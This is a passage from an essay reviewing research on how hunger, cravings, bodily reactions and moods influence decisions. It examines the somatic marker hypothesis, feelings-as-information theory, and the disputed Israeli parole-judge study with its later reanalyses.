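Loewenstein objects that this doesn't explain why people are so much more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about other things, or why shops that pipe the smell of baking into a mall sell more biscuits. He also cites Walter Mischel's experiments with children, who could ring a bell to get a lesser treat at once or wait for a better one. They found it harder to wait when they could see either treat. If only value and delay mattered, seeing the better treat should have helped. A photograph of the better treat did help, presumably because it reminded them of the reward without making them hungrier.

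His other example is a study that asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most changed their minds once labour began. None did so before labour, although hyperbolic discounting should have led at least some to change their minds as the birth approached.

Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, defends hyperbolic discounting but concedes that on its own it can't explain a sudden craving set off by a television programme about drugs, which brings the drug no closer. He also objects to the visceral theory, arguing that if craving regularly makes a drug more valuable, an experienced addict should learn to take this into account and come to want the drug consistently instead of in bursts. Loewenstein's second and fifth propositions offer the answer that people remain bad at taking future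 cravings into account, but the strength of this answer depends on whether they really fail to learn.

Ainslie adds that craving depends partly on whether people expect to give in to it. Observant Orthodox Jews, who never smoke on the Sabbath, report that they don't crave cigarettes that day. He suggests that a person who is unsure of her resolve takes a reminder of what she craves as a sign that she may lapse, which increases her appetite and makes a lapse more likely. If so, her craving reflects her view of her own resolve as well as the state of her body.

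### Is a changed want just a changed preference?

Levine (2001), in *The Significance of Visceral Phenomena and Emotions in Decision-Making in Economic Analysis*, objects to Loewenstein that none of this requires a special theory. On this view, a hungry person wants food more, so she chooses it and gets what she wants. Levine argues that choices driven by visceral factors are often easy to reconcile with utility maximisation, the assumption that people choose whatever they value most, and that any choice consistent with utility maximisation is by definition consistent with self-interest. He makes an exception for addiction.

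The words "by definition" weaken the objection, because if every choice counts as self-interested simply because the person made it, no behaviour could ever show that someone had acted against her interests. It is also unclear why addiction should be an exception. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went further and argued that even addicts choose with a realistic view of the consequences. Loewenstein replies that if this were true, addicts would buy their drugs in bulk to save time and money, which they don't. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would rationally choose the rapid decline that many addictions bring.

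His general reply to the objection is the list of differences between visceral factors and tastes. The list shows that becoming hungry is unlike acquiring a new taste, but not that a hungry person chooses badly. People want umbrellas only when it rains, and nobody thinks that irrational. The stronger evidence is that people take precautions against some of their future wants, though not against wanting an umbrella. Some alcoholics take Antabuse, a drug that makes them ill if they drink, and some smokers go into the wilderness without cigarettes.

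Such precautions show that what people want when calm conflicts with what they want when driven by a strong need or feeling, but they don't show which wish is right. Loewenstein generally sides with the calm wishes, because they are much more constant over time and closer to what the person would want without the visceral factors. But he also holds that calm people underestimate what they will later feel, and he describes the pregnant women as rather cavalier about their own future pain. A woman who refuses anaesthesia in advance and then asks for it in labour may therefore have been wrong to refuse it.

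## The case that feelings supply information for choice

Loewenstein's cases mostly concern people whose strong feelings drove them to do things they regretted. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a patient with roughly the opposite problem. Elliot, also known as EVR, had lost his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, to a brain tumour. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, report that he did as well as other people, or better, on tests of memory, attention and knowledge of social rules. But he could not plan ahead, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and others with similar damage also had difficulty feeling and expressing emotion, and Damasio came to think this was why they chose badly.

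If he is right, feelings usually help people choose. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reached a similar view by studying moods. In their account, a feeling is evidence about whatever aroused it, and it misleads people mainly when they mistake its source. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, also psychologists, argue that two unpleasant emotions can affect a judgement in opposite ways.

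### Bodily reactions learned from past outcomes

According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), when a choice turns out badly, the person's heart, gut, muscles and sweat glands react. After enough such experiences, merely considering the same option brings back some of the reaction. This returning reaction, the somatic marker, inclines her to drop the option before she has worked out what is wrong with it. Good outcomes also leave markers, which draw her towards an option. She then has to weigh the pros and cons of only the few options that still look promising. Damasio thinks the markers matter most when the outcomes are too uncertain to calculate.

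A person may experience a somatic marker as a gut feeling or not notice it at all. Damasio calls the route through the body the "body loop", but he also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain simulates the expected bodily reaction without the body having to produce it.

On this theory, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links each option to the reaction that past outcomes produced. People with damage there can still reason about the options one at a time, but they have no quick way to rule any out. They therefore either deliberate at great length or pick something other people would have dismissed at once.

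### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce these difficulties in the laboratory. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. The player knows that some decks are worse than others, but not which ones, or that the game will end after 100 cards. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give these payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

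| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who draws ten cards from deck A or B wins $1,000 but loses $1,250. Ten cards from deck C or D bring in only $500 but lose $250, so the player does best by choosing those decks despite the smaller wins.

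Dunn and colleagues summarise the Iowa results. In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex went on preferring the bad ones. A second study measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Both patients and healthy players reacted to wins and losses, but only the healthy players developed a reaction before taking a card, and it was stronger when they were about to take one from a bad deck. The Iowa group interpreted these anticipatory reactions as somatic markers.

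In a third study, published in 1997, the researchers interrupted the game every ten cards or so to ask players what they thought was going on. They reported that the ten healthy players began to sweat before taking bad cards, and to favour the good decks, before they had even a hunch about which decks were good. About three in ten of these healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally. Three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly.

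These are two separate findings about feeling and choice. The healthy players apparently made good choices before they could state any reasons for them, while the three patients had the right reasons but did not act on them. Charlie T., the former heroin addict Loewenstein describes, also acted against reasons he understood. Loewenstein would say Charlie did so because he felt too much, whereas Damasio would say the patients did so because they felt too little.

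### What players know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The Iowa researchers had only asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such open questions, especially things they aren't yet sure of.

Maia and McClelland therefore had 20 students play the game and answer much more specific questions, first after 20 cards and then after every ten more. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. Another 20 students answered the original Iowa questions. The two groups played about equally well, so the detailed questions did not seem to have taught anyone the game.

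Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The cards come in a fixed order, and the $100 decks pay better early on. A player can judge only from the cards she has seen, so they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid her best so far. By this standard, most students could identify a good deck from the first round of questions onwards, and they identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who chose well could also give roughly accurate figures to justify the choice. One woman could not, but she could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks.

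If players know this much, their sweating may result from that knowledge rather than guide them to it. It may also reflect how variable a deck's payoffs are rather than how bad the deck is, since the bad decks in the original game have the most variable payoffs. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that gave the good decks the more variable payoffs. Players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them than from the bad ones.

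### The Iowa group's reply

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) answered that their theory had never required players to be ignorant. They said its central claim is that emotional signals assist reasoning, whether or not the person is conscious of them. In their view, the students who knew the good decks but did not always choose them showed again that knowledge isn't enough. They also asked why, if sweating results from knowledge, the patients who understood the game did not sweat before taking bad cards.

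Dunn and colleagues call the first answer something of a retreat, because the Iowa group had earlier emphasised that the signals guide people before conscious knowledge does. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that the students' choices had a simpler explanation. A player who isn't certain which deck is best should sometimes try the others to find out. Maia and McClelland's 2004 paper had already suggested that the patients' brain damage might cut the connections from knowledge both to action and to the sweat glands. In that case, the lack of sweating would accompany the bad choices without causing them.

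The patients' difficulty may also have little to do with gut feelings. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty, so a player must abandon a deck that has paid well so far. Patients with this damage struggle with such reversals even in very simple games, where they can report that the rules have changed but keep responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. This is a problem for Damasio's theory, because people without somatic markers should have struggled with the reordered decks too. Bechara and colleagues reply that abandoning a deck requires a stop signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland point out that the damaged region also connects directly to parts of the brain that select actions, so the signal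 need not involve the body.

### Where the hypothesis stands

Healthy players do not play the game as well as either side assumed. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the choices of Maia and McClelland's 40 students. A student choosing at random would take about 25 cards from each deck. Those asked the original questions took 27 from deck B, and those asked the detailed ones took 22, but both groups took only about 14 from deck A. The students seem to have cared more about how often a deck won than about what it paid in the long run. If bodily warnings or conscious knowledge had guided them well, they would have avoided B about as much as A.

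The link between sweating and choice is real but weak. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success. In the eight studies that compared decks, players sweated slightly more before choosing from the bad ones. That correlation was 0.10 (a Cohen's d of about 0.2), and publication bias has probably inflated it.

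These correlations mostly compare people with one another, whereas Damasio's claim is about whether a reaction changes the choice that follows it. People who sweat more during the game may simply be more absorbed in it and so play better. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) compared each of 49 players with themselves across 100 choices. When a player's reaction before a card was one standard deviation above their own average, their odds of choosing from a bad deck were 14% higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 53%. The effect appeared mainly in the first 30 cards.

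If the reaction works as a warning, it should make a bad choice less likely. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that it signals risk early in the game and leads players to avoid that risk only once they have some idea of what the decks do. That would fit the theory, but they did not find a reliable effect of this kind later in the game.

They also note that even supporters of the hypothesis consider the evidence for the body loop its weakest part, because little of it shows that bodily reactions cause choices. The as-if loop protects the theory from some of this criticism, since a player who chooses well without sweating may have had a simulated reaction. But it also makes the theory harder to refute and weakens the claim that the body itself is involved. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, dismisses the hypothesis as a weakened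 version of the James–Lange theory, the nineteenth-century view that people feel afraid because they sense their bodies reacting.

Emotion may still help people make decisions. Elliot's troubles were real, and the choices of the patients who knew which decks were bad still need an explanation. But the card game does not show that bodily reactions guide healthy people before they know what they are doing. Losing such reactions is also not always a handicap, since Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients with this damage decide better than healthy people in some tasks.

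### Reading a mood as an answer

*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) proposes that people often make a judgement by asking themselves, in effect, "How do I feel about this?" This is sensible when the feeling is integral to the judgement. But people notice a feeling more readily than its source, and they tend to assume that it is about whatever they are thinking of. They can therefore easily mistake an incidental feeling for an integral one.

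When Schwarz and Clore began their work around 1980, the leading explanation of mood effects was that people in a good mood remember more of the good things in their lives and so judge their lives more favourably. Schwarz doubted this, partly because life felt better to him on good days without his recalling anything in particular.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a person learns the source of her mood. In an invented example, a woman would rate her life 7 out of 10 based on what she knows about it, but 4 based on her bad mood alone. If she gives the mood a third of the weight, she answers 6. If she decides that the rain caused her mood, she stops treating it as evidence about her life and answers 7. If she thinks she feels bad in spite of something that ought to cheer her up, she should trust the feeling more, and if she gives it half the weight, she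 answers 5.5. Her mood is equally bad in all three cases, but her answer changes with her explanation of it. If memory were responsible, her explanation should make no difference, because the sad memories would still be in her mind.

The explanation need not be true, so researchers can test the prediction by supplying a false one. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore asked 61 students to describe a happy or a sad event from their own lives in detail. The students did this in a room that Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall as small, dark and soundproofed. Some students were told that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and the rest were told nothing. Sad students judged their lives less harshly if they had been told that the room was depressing, and more harshly if they had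 been told that it was elating. Happy students' judgements did not depend on what they had heard about the room.

Schwarz at first thought that people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones. He now thinks that a bad mood makes people more analytical, because it signals that something is wrong and deserves attention. A good mood signals that all is well, so people rely more on habit and general impressions. A mild bad mood could therefore improve a decision that depends on details.

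Moods should also matter more when people have little other information to use, such as when they are in a hurry or know little about the subject. The same mood can have opposite effects depending on what people ask themselves. Schwarz describes an experiment in which happy and sad people listed birds. Happy people took their mood as a yes and stopped sooner when they asked themselves whether they were satisfied with what they had done, but carried on longer when they asked whether they were enjoying the task, because they again took their mood as a yes.

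Discovering the source of a feeling does not guarantee a better judgement. An interviewer who knows she is in a bad mood may blame it for all her doubts about a candidate, including those the candidate himself raised, and so rate him too highly. Still, if Schwarz and Clore are right, people can often discount the moods that Doris would count as defeaters.

Most studies of mood cannot show whether this account is correct. A study that only puts people in a good or bad mood and compares their choices may show that mood affects choice, but not why it does. According to *Feelings as information*, an earlier chapter on the theory, a proper test must change how informative people think a feeling is.

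### Fear and anger

People learn from a mood mainly whether things seem good or bad, but an emotion is more specific. Schwarz notes that anger and sadness can both follow a loss, but an angry person holds someone responsible. Because an emotion is about something in particular, people are also less likely to misread an emotion than a mood. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most once it has faded into a mood.

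Lerner and Keltner built their appraisal-tendency account on these differences. An appraisal is a person's reading of a situation, such as how certain she is of what is happening and who controls it. They propose that each emotion inclines a person to see new events as she saw the event that aroused it. Fear involves uncertainty and a lack of control, so a frightened person tends to see the next situation as uncertain and beyond her control. Anger involves more certainty and sense of control, so an angry person should think the same risk smaller and be more willing to take it.

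*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports that frightened people judged risks pessimistically and avoided them, while angry people judged them optimistically and took them. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened ones. Theories that consider only whether a feeling is pleasant would instead predict similar effects from fear and anger. Han, Lerner and Keltner, in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, extend the findings on risk to how much people think things are worth.

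Schwarz accepts this pattern and explains it by saying that fear and anger supply different information. Opposite effects of the two emotions would therefore be evidence against a theory based on pleasantness alone, but would not show whether his explanation or Lerner and Keltner's is better.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a driver nearly hits a woman on her way to a meeting about investing her savings. Lerner and Keltner predict that she will prefer the safer fund if she is still frightened when she arrives, but will be readier to accept risk if she is furious with the driver. Neither Damasio's theory nor the original work on moods predicts that fear and anger would have these opposite effects.

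Schwarz and Clore predict instead that her feeling will stop affecting her choice once she attributes it to the near miss, or even wrongly to strong coffee. Loewenstein holds that a feeling's influence depends on its strength, so his theory of visceral factors gives no reason to expect this effect, and recognising his craving did not help Charlie T.

Damasio's distinctive prediction is that an investor with no feelings about an investment would choose worse, even if she knew all the relevant facts. In Schwarz and Clore's experiment, by contrast, sad students who blamed the room for their mood seem to have relied on what else they knew, and they rated their lives much as students in no particular mood did. The prediction and this result are compatible if people can do without feelings when they know a great deal, as they do about their own lives, but not when they must learn from a confusing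 run of wins and losses.

The effects of hunger on a single person can distinguish Schwarz's account from Loewenstein's. Schwarz treats hunger as information about the state of the body. Reminding a woman that she skipped lunch should not make a sandwich less appealing, because she already knows her hunger means she needs food. But if she is interviewing someone and has mistaken her irritability for dislike of him, the same reminder should make her judge him less harshly. Loewenstein's theory implies that eating before the interview would help her more than the reminder.

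## The case that reported effects are overstated, and the parole board study

Loewenstein, Damasio, and Schwarz and Clore disagree about how feelings and bodily states change choices, but they all assume the change is large enough to need a theory. Sceptics doubt this, though they rarely claim that hunger or tiredness has no effect at all. They argue that the usual ways of analysing and publishing research make weak effects look strong, and the example they cite most often is a study of Israeli parole judges.

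### How weak effects come to look strong

When researchers test for an effect that doesn't exist, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive by the usual standard. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a researcher who leaves out a few odd-looking participants, gets the result she expected and stops there may believe she has only tidied her data.

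The p-values in a set of published studies can show signs of selective publication. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Replication Index, a blog about research methods, describes a test called the p-curve, which looks at how the significant p-values are spread. If there is no effect and only results that were significant by chance were published, the p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect produces more of them close to 0.

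Publication bias can greatly inflate even a real effect. Suppose tiredness shifts some judgement by a d of 0.2, and many laboratories each compare 25 tired people with 25 rested ones. With samples of this size, a difference must reach a d of about 0.57 to be significant. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate in the expected direction will be at least that large, which is nearly three times the true effect. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments and found that the original effects were, on average, twice as large as those in the repeats.

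These are reasons to discount published effects in general, but they don't show which ones are wrong. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) points out that the effect reported in an individual study can be too large to believe. One of his examples is a study that found a correlation of 0.54 between how much country music American radio stations played and suicide among white people. If the music had so strong an effect, he argues, there would have been a mass suicide at a Dolly Parton concert he attended.

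Lakens suggests comparing a surprising effect with effects whose size is already known. The effect in the parole study was a Cohen's d of 1.96. A d of 2 is roughly the difference in height between young Dutch men and women, which anyone can see in the street. Lakens also searched a review of effects in social psychology for any of that size. Among the closest were two findings that he calls almost tautologies: personality is stable over time (1.76), and juries usually reach the verdict that most jurors favoured at the start (1.62).

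### What the parole judges did

In Israel, prisoners can ask a parole board for early release after serving two-thirds of their sentence. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average, and their two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. About four-fifths of the rulings were on parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as by removing a tracking device.

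A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two breaks to eat: a sandwich and fruit at around ten in the morning, and lunch. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of the day. This rate fell to nearly zero by the first break, returned to about 65% after it, and fell again before lunch. It recovered after lunch, then fell once more during the afternoon.

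Danziger and colleagues checked whether differences between prisoners could explain the pattern. They controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms, whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and each judge's general leniency. They also added the share of favourable rulings so far that day, to test whether judges had a daily quota of releases and refused everyone once they had filled it. A quota should make a judge who has granted many requests less likely to grant the next, but such judges were more likely to grant it. Prisoners heard early in a session still had an advantage after all these controls.

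Danziger and colleagues proposed that repeated decisions drain a judge's mental resources and so make the default, leaving the prisoner where he is, more attractive, but they called this speculation. In support, they showed that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). They had not measured the judges' mental resources or mood, and since every break was a meal, they could not separate the effect of eating from that of resting. They were much more confident that something irrelevant to the law had influenced the rulings, and they ended by suggesting that "justice is what the judge ate for breakfast" might be a fair caricature of human decisions in general.

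Others were also less careful about the cause. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who edited the parole board paper for the journal, wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that hunger and fatigue probably both contributed. In Time's *When Lunch Is Served, So Is Justice*, Danziger himself presents mental drain as an easy explanation of the judges' behaviour.

Hunger is the weaker of Kahneman's two explanations. The morning session averaged about eight cases, or less than an hour of hearings, which seems early for a judge to become so hungry. Hunger should also depend on the time since the last meal rather than the number of cases heard. When Danziger and colleagues put both into one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. The two rise together, so the analysis can't fully separate their effects, but the result doesn't support hunger as the explanation.

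### Is the effect impossibly large?

The figure of 1.96 comes from Glöckner, who compared a release rate of 65% for the first ruling in a session with 5% for the last. The odds of release are 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86 at the start and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 at the end, which gives an odds ratio of about 35. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, a standard conversion, gives a d of 1.96.

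Lakens argues that if hunger affected the mind this strongly, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate before lunch. He adds that people tend to be drowsy after lunch, when these judges were most lenient. He concludes that we should dismiss the finding unless someone can explain how so large an effect could come about.

A survey in the original paper supports him. Danziger and colleagues found that parole board members were unaware that a case's position affected the ruling. It would be strange for a judge's willingness to release people to collapse three times a day without the judge, the criminologist or the social worker noticing.

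But 1.96 is the largest figure these data can give, because it compares the two extremes. Danziger and colleagues also compared the first three rulings of a session with the last three, among men with a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison term. Depending on how long the men had served, 52% to 63% succeeded in the early group and 9% to 27% in the late one. A fall from 60% to 20% corresponds to a d of about 1, which is still much larger than most effects in psychology but no longer comparable to the height difference between men and women.

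Lakens's argument, which is also about psychological causes, is a good reason to doubt that hunger or fatigue produced the whole pattern, but it doesn't explain what did. The pattern is unlikely to be the result of reanalysing the data until something turned up, because the fall is obvious in a simple graph of the rulings. If the judges were not responding to their own state, the cases they heard late in a session probably differed from those they heard early.

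### Who came last

In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor who studies judges' decisions, calls the finding too neat to be plausible and suspects that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary. However, in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), Rachlinski and Wistrich review a wide range of studies and conclude that several factors outside the law do affect rulings.

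Later in 2011, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard published a short reply based on the original data, further data of their own and interviews with people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) summarises their objections. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that a board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before it takes a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually come last in each session. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. They also suspected that lawyers with several clients present their strongest cases first.

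Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their analysis. They did not report whether this made the effect of case order smaller, though Glöckner thinks it must have. They also denied that cases were ordered by prison, but they had records of the prison for only five of the 50 days.

Lawyers alone probably cannot explain the pattern. In the most extreme case, every prisoner at the start of a session would have a lawyer and nobody at the end would. If each group succeeded at its usual rate, the release rate would fall 20 points, from 35% to 15%. The actual drop was about 60 points. The order in which lawyers presented their clients might add to the 20 points, but nobody has measured by how much.

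Early and late cases may also differ in how often they were postponed. Danziger and colleagues counted a postponed decision as a refusal, because the prisoner stayed in prison either way. Postponements made up 48% of the refusals, or nearly a third of all rulings. According to *Long Road to Freedom*, a study based on observing Israeli parole hearings, postponed hearings and late documents are the main reasons prisoners' release is delayed. A judge who is waiting for a report has a good reason to postpone, however alert she feels. If boards tended to leave incomplete files until the end of a session, refusals counted this way would be more common then.

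### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner proposed an explanation that works even if cases arrive in random order. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. A judge who wants her break on time will avoid starting a long case just before it, so the last cases she hears will tend to be short, and short cases are mostly refusals.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a judge has 15 minutes per session, and a refusal takes 5 minutes while a release takes 8. She decides every case correctly and never tires. If the next case would take her past the limit, she stops and hears that case first after the break.

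Say she begins with two refusals, which take 10 minutes. If the next prisoner deserves release, his case won't fit into the remaining 5 minutes, so it opens the next session. His release leaves 7 minutes in that session, enough for a refusal but not for another release. In this example the third ruling of a session can never be a release, because the first two take at least 10 minutes.

If four prisoners in ten deserve release and the prisoners appear in random order, over many sessions releases make up 60% of first rulings, 21% of second rulings and none of the third rulings. An observer might conclude that the judge grew harsher as she tired, although she treated every prisoner as he deserved.

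Glöckner's simulation applies the same reasoning to realistic numbers, in these steps:

1. A computer generates 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
2. It gives each case a length. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and the others 5.21, as in the real data, with random variation around both averages.
3. The simulated judge hears cases until the next one would take the session past 60 minutes. That case becomes the first of the next session.
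4. The computer then works out the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

The share of favourable cases began at about 45% and fell almost to zero because favourable cases tend to take longer, so fewer of them fit near the end of a session. Almost any case fits in 15 minutes, but only 12% of favourable cases would fit in 5 minutes, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. With 5 minutes left, only about 13% of the cases that the judge could still hear are therefore favourable.

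This explanation only works if judges have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. Glöckner replies that a rough guess is enough, and that a judge might make one from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. When he simulated a judge who cannot guess at all and stops after the first case that overruns, the share of favourable rulings stayed level.

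Even then, the way the researchers handled their data could produce a fall. Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph because few sessions lasted that long. A case that overruns is more likely to be long, and therefore to be favourable, so the omission removes too many favourable rulings. When Glöckner left out the same share of cases for the judge without foresight, and also made each ruling slightly resemble the one before, her release rate fell by about 15 points.

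Glöckner concludes that time management and the omitted cases could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. That leaves at least 15 points of the original fall unexplained, and possibly most of the fall. His account explains the first session of the day especially poorly. Release rates were high at the start of that session, even though a judge would seldom hold a long case over from the previous day. The real rates also began at 65%, compared with 45% in the simulation, and fell more smoothly.

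### Does granting parole tire a judge?

If fatigue did contribute in the way Danziger and colleagues suggested, with release taking more mental effort than refusal, a judge who has just released several prisoners should be more tired than one who has refused them all, and so less likely to release the next. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) tested this prediction on the original rulings in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*.

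The rulings showed the opposite. At a given position in a session, each release the judge had already granted multiplied the odds of another release by about 1.4. Each case she had already heard, whatever its outcome, cut the odds by about a third. If a prisoner would have an even chance of release now, hearing one more case first lowers his chance to about 40% if that case ends in a refusal, but only to 49% if it ends in a release. Most of the fall within a session therefore follows refusals, which were supposed to be the easy rulings.

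The result may partly reflect differences between judges. If some judges' release rates fall faster than others', an analysis that treats all judges alike will tend to find that releases follow releases. When Daljord and colleagues let each judge have a separate pattern, the link between successive releases was on average about half as strong. The results still clearly contradicted the theory for two of the eight judges, fitted all its predictions for one, and were inconclusive for the other five.

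Daljord and colleagues also confirmed that the time elapsed in a session made no difference once they accounted for the number of cases. The fall remained when they used all 1,112 rulings, so the original graph's omission of late cases did not create it. They do not rule out a more general kind of fatigue. A tired judge might deliberate less and go by first impressions, but they point out that this could just as easily make her more lenient as less, so it is hard to test with these data.

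### More rulings from the same boards

Two of the original researchers, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, later worked with two economists to collect more records from the same setting. Their paper, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), covers 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. They mainly wanted to know whether early release makes people less likely to return to prison. They used the order of cases as a natural experiment, so they had to check closely whether that order was close to random.

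The release rate fell again, but only from about 60% to about 30%. After adjustment for differences between judges, days and prisoners, each place later in a session lowered a prisoner's chance of release by 1.4 percentage points. A prisoner with a 60% chance if heard first would have had about a 46% chance if heard ten places later, which is a d of about 0.3. That is well within the normal range for psychology, and Lakens's objection does not apply to it.

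Meier and colleagues suggest that they found a smaller fall in approvals than the original study partly because they kept the last cases of each session. They also left out postponed cases, which became more common later in a session. The original study counted these as refusals, which would tend to make its fall steeper.

In the new records, prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had observed, but this seems to have had only a small effect on release rates. Prisoners among the first three in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to be released. Multiplied together, these figures account for a difference of about 3 points. Meier and colleagues also found the fall in release rates when they looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers.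 Eleven other characteristics, including sentence length and behaviour in prison, did not clearly vary with position in the session.

The evidence for Glöckner's explanation was also weak. If judges held long cases over until after a break, cases at the start of a session should have lasted longer, but they did not. Dropping the first three or the last three cases of each session reduced the fall in favorable rulings but did not remove it.

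This is better evidence than the original study, but it also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded two-thirds of their initial 2,360 cases. They explain each exclusion and show that many alternative choices lead to similar results, but such choices can allow flexible analysis.

It is also still unclear how the order of cases was set. According to the 2011 paper, it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. In the later records, about 60% of prisoners had no lawyer, and officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order at random, though delays to vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said that boards worked through one prison at a time and left unrepresented prisoners until last. If an unrecorded factor put weaker cases later, it could still explain the remaining fall. Meier and colleagues calculate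 that, to do so, such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the ones they could measure.

Chatziathanasiou concludes from the earlier objections that there is no "hungry judge" effect. That may well be right about hunger, since neither set of records includes a measure of it. But the newer rulings make it likely that a prisoner's place in the queue did affect these boards' decisions, though much less than the famous graph suggests. Fatigue from making decisions is a reasonable but unproven explanation. People have used the 2011 study to argue for automating legal decisions, since machines don't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou objects that using such doubtful evidence exaggerates the problem and undermines trust in courts.

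### Other courts

If deciding case after case makes judges fall back on refusal, the same should happen elsewhere, but studies of American asylum judges do not show this. Meier and colleagues cite work by Plonsky and others on judges who hear up to five asylum cases a day, where the applicants heard first were less likely to succeed. Meier and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from the parole study's because of the kind of decision, the judges or the much shorter list of cases.

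Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue also studied asylum judges, together with loan officers and baseball umpires. According to Daljord and colleagues, the three found that a favourable decision made the next one less likely to be favourable, the opposite of what happened on the parole boards. Chen and his co-authors attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. A judge who thinks this way would make the same error whether or not she had eaten.

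Weather might influence judges through their bodies or moods, and one study found that they were harsher on hot days. The legal scholar Holger Spamann disputes this finding in a comment, *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. Doctors' decisions also vary with the time of day, but the kinds of patients they see may vary too, as the Swedish nurses' callers probably did.

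The timing or order of rulings is therefore poor evidence of how hunger affects a judge, because meals, rest, the number of decisions and the mix of cases all change together. Judges who fast during Ramadan offer a more direct test, since they go without food all day however many cases they hear.

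## Whether hunger changes choices that do not involve food

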